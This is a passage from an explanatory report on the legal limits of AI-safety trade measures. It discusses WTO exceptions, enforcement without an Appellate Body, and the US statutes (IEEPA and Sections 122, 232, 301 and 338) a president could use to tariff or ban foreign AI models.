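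An AI club could copy the flexible membership rule, but its legal position would be weaker. The natural-resources exception does not cover AI safety, so the club would have to show that its tariffs were *necessary* to protect life or health, whereas a conservation measure only has to *relate* to conservation. It would be very hard to show this for a tariff on an outsider's shoes, but easier for a restriction on its riskiest models.

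### Enforcement without an appeals court

A government that lost a WTO case could still keep its AI measure for years. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to function since 2019 because members could not agree on new judges. If the losing government appeals, the appeal goes unheard and the ruling does not take effect. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports 25 of these "appeals into the void", four in the past year. Many governments choose not to appeal so that disputes can end.

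The outcome depends partly on which country complains. The EU, China, Japan and several dozen other WTO members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States has not joined them. A Chinese complaint against a European AI charge could therefore lead to a binding decision, while an American one might not. The EU has also given itself the power to retaliate when an opponent blocks a case by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

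A country that loses a WTO case has to change its measure, but it doesn't have to compensate the winner for past losses. If it refuses to change the measure, the winner may withdraw trade benefits of similar value. Antigua won its gambling case, but the United States kept most of its restrictions. In 2007 the WTO allowed Antigua to suspend up to $21 million a year in obligations to American owners of intellectual property, which was too little to put much pressure on the United States. WTO law thus restrains large economies mainly when they want other countries to obey it too, or when the complainant is large enough to retaliate effectively.

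### What an American president can impose

Domestic courts can stop a measure faster. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. The government has estimated refunds of about $166 billion for more than 330,000 importers, according to National Law Review's *The Government Challenges Broad IEEPA Tariff Refunds*. A president who wanted to impose a charge on foreign AI for safety reasons would need to use a different law. The Procurement Lawyer's *IEEPA Tariffs Struck Down, Replacement Tariffs Expired* (2026) lists four.

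| Law | What it allows | Use for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Section 122 | Up to 15% for 150 days, against a large balance-of-payments deficit | Almost none |
| Section 232 | Tariffs on imports that threaten national security | Chips and robots, but not online services |
| Section 301 | Tariffs and other responses to unfair practices that burden American commerce | Possible if lax AI rules count as unfair |
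| Section 338 | Up to 50% on countries that discriminate against American commerce | Only a response to foreign rules that single out Americans |

The Trump administration replaced its emergency tariffs with a 10% worldwide tariff under Section 122. In May, a divided trade court held that this tariff was also unlawful, because the deficits the government cited were not the kind Congress meant in 1974. An appeals court let the government keep collecting the tariff during the appeal (ABC News, *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now*, 2026). The tariff expired in July, but the appeal continues. In December, 24 states were still arguing that they had the right to sue (McLoone, *States Tell Fed. Circ. Downstream Tariff Costs Grant Standing*, 2026).

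The administration then turned to Section 301, the most promising of the four for AI because it also allows fees on foreign services. It put tariffs on 60 economies for failing to ban imports made with forced labour, according to Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation*. These tariffs penalise a country for what it imports, much as Trager and colleagues would withdraw a certificate from a state that kept buying uncertified AI. Importers and several states argue that Section 301 does not permit such broad tariffs on that ground. The trade court heard the case on 30 September 2026 and had not ruled when Mondaq's article appeared in October. If the government wins, a later president could more easily call weak AI regulation an unfair practice.

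The tariffs that the administration proposed in November also rely on Section 301. They include 20% on most Chinese products, according to PBS News' *How Trump's newest tariffs could impact Americans and the economy* (2026). Section 338 is a less secure legal basis. In a challenge to 50% tariffs on Canadian goods, former trade officials have told the trade court that Section 301 effectively replaced Section 338, the National Law Review reports.

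A president may find it easier to ban a foreign model than to impose a charge on it. The Supreme Court's ruling concerned tariffs, so IEEPA still allows a president to block some foreign transactions in a declared emergency. However, the act exempts imports of "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption in 2020 when they stopped the first attempt to restrict TikTok. A developer that publishes its model's weights could argue that the weights are exempt too. The tariff rulings do not affect chip export controls, which rest on a separate law. Congress could authorise a safety charge on imports, but the Constitution forbids export taxes, so the United States could not adopt the ones that Mavroidis and Tarr want club members to impose.
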